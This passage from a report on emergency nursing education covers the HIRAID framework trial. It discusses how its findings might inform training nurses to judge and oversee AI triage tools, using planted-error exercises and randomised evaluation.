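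A randomised trial in 29 departments provides a stronger test. Every department eventually adopts the framework, but they start at different times in random order (a stepped-wedge design), so researchers can compare departments that have started with those still waiting. Considine and colleagues trained 162 instructors, who taught nurses in their own departments. More than 1,300 nurses had completed the course by November 2023.

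*Reducing inpatient deterioration and improving patient safety in emergency departments* (Curtis, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) presents the trial as evidence that the framework protects patients after admission. A companion paper, *Use of the structured emergency nursing framework HIRAID® improves patient experience* (Curtis, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), reports that patients themselves noticed a benefit. More than 2,500 patients and carers reported clearer communication and a better understanding of their care, according to Deakin University's *The nursing system saving lives in emergency departments* (2025).

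The trial's registry entry, ANZCTR's *The impact of the HIRAID emergency nursing program* (2021), classes it as retrospectively registered, meaning that the researchers registered it after it had begun. This is a weakness because early registration protects against researchers changing their main outcome after seeing some of the data.

The trial also tested more than a course. Considine and colleagues studied what helped or hindered 670 nurses at the trial sites and designed the programme around what they found. They accept that education alone has a limited effect on behaviour. Another large Australian trial also used a carefully designed strategy, this time to improve stroke care in 26 emergency departments, but did not achieve the gains seen earlier in specialist stroke units. Staff interviewed afterwards described having too many nurses to teach, doubts about the evidence, and protocols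 that were harder to follow than they looked.

### What carries over to AI tools

Better assessment skills should help nurses catch some of an AI tool's mistakes. HIRAID's simulation study suggests that a workshop can improve how nurses recognise signs of urgency. In laboratory research, a tutorial on a model reduced over-reliance only among people who were good at the task, which also supports teaching clinical skills first.

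Those skills might not always improve reliance. A nurse who is more confident after a clinical course may keep her own triage category when the tool correctly recommends a different one. The HIRAID studies can't show whether this happens, because the nurses had no recommendations to accept or reject.

HIRAID's teaching methods may be easier to transfer to AI training than its effects. In an earlier feasibility study, 70% of nurses found workshops helpful, compared with 55% for online modules and 49% for written material. A hospital could train a few of its own nurses to run workshops on its AI tool, using simulated patients and planted errors. In the exercises, nurses should judge a recommendation as well as recall facts about the tool. Considine and colleagues cite a review of 25 studies of emergency nurse education, which found that very few courses addressed this kind of evaluation.

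Hospitals could also adapt regular case reviews. In Brooks's article, Chris Dellinger, an emergency department director and then president of the Emergency Nurses Association, describes choosing several patients' charts each month to discuss with her triage nurses. Brooks also cites a 2023 review by Butler, Anderson and Jull as evidence that regular education improves triage accuracy. With an AI tool, these discussions could include wrong recommendations that nurses accepted, as well as those they overrode.

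Becker's Hospital Review's *AI and triage redesign inside Inspira Health's emergency department transformation* describes an American hospital group that uses the AI tool KATE. Data from the tool feeds a performance dashboard for each nurse, which helps educators decide who needs more teaching. Such a dashboard is useful only if it scores nurses against a reference standard and not by how often they agree with the tool.

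A hospital group could test a course on its AI tool with the same design as the HIRAID trial. Departments that already use the tool would start the course in random order, and nurses in all of them would take the same planted-error test at each stage. Because every department would already have the tool, its introduction alone could not explain a difference between trained and waiting departments. The TriageGO study's results could simply reflect the tool's introduction, so they cannot be read as evidence about training.
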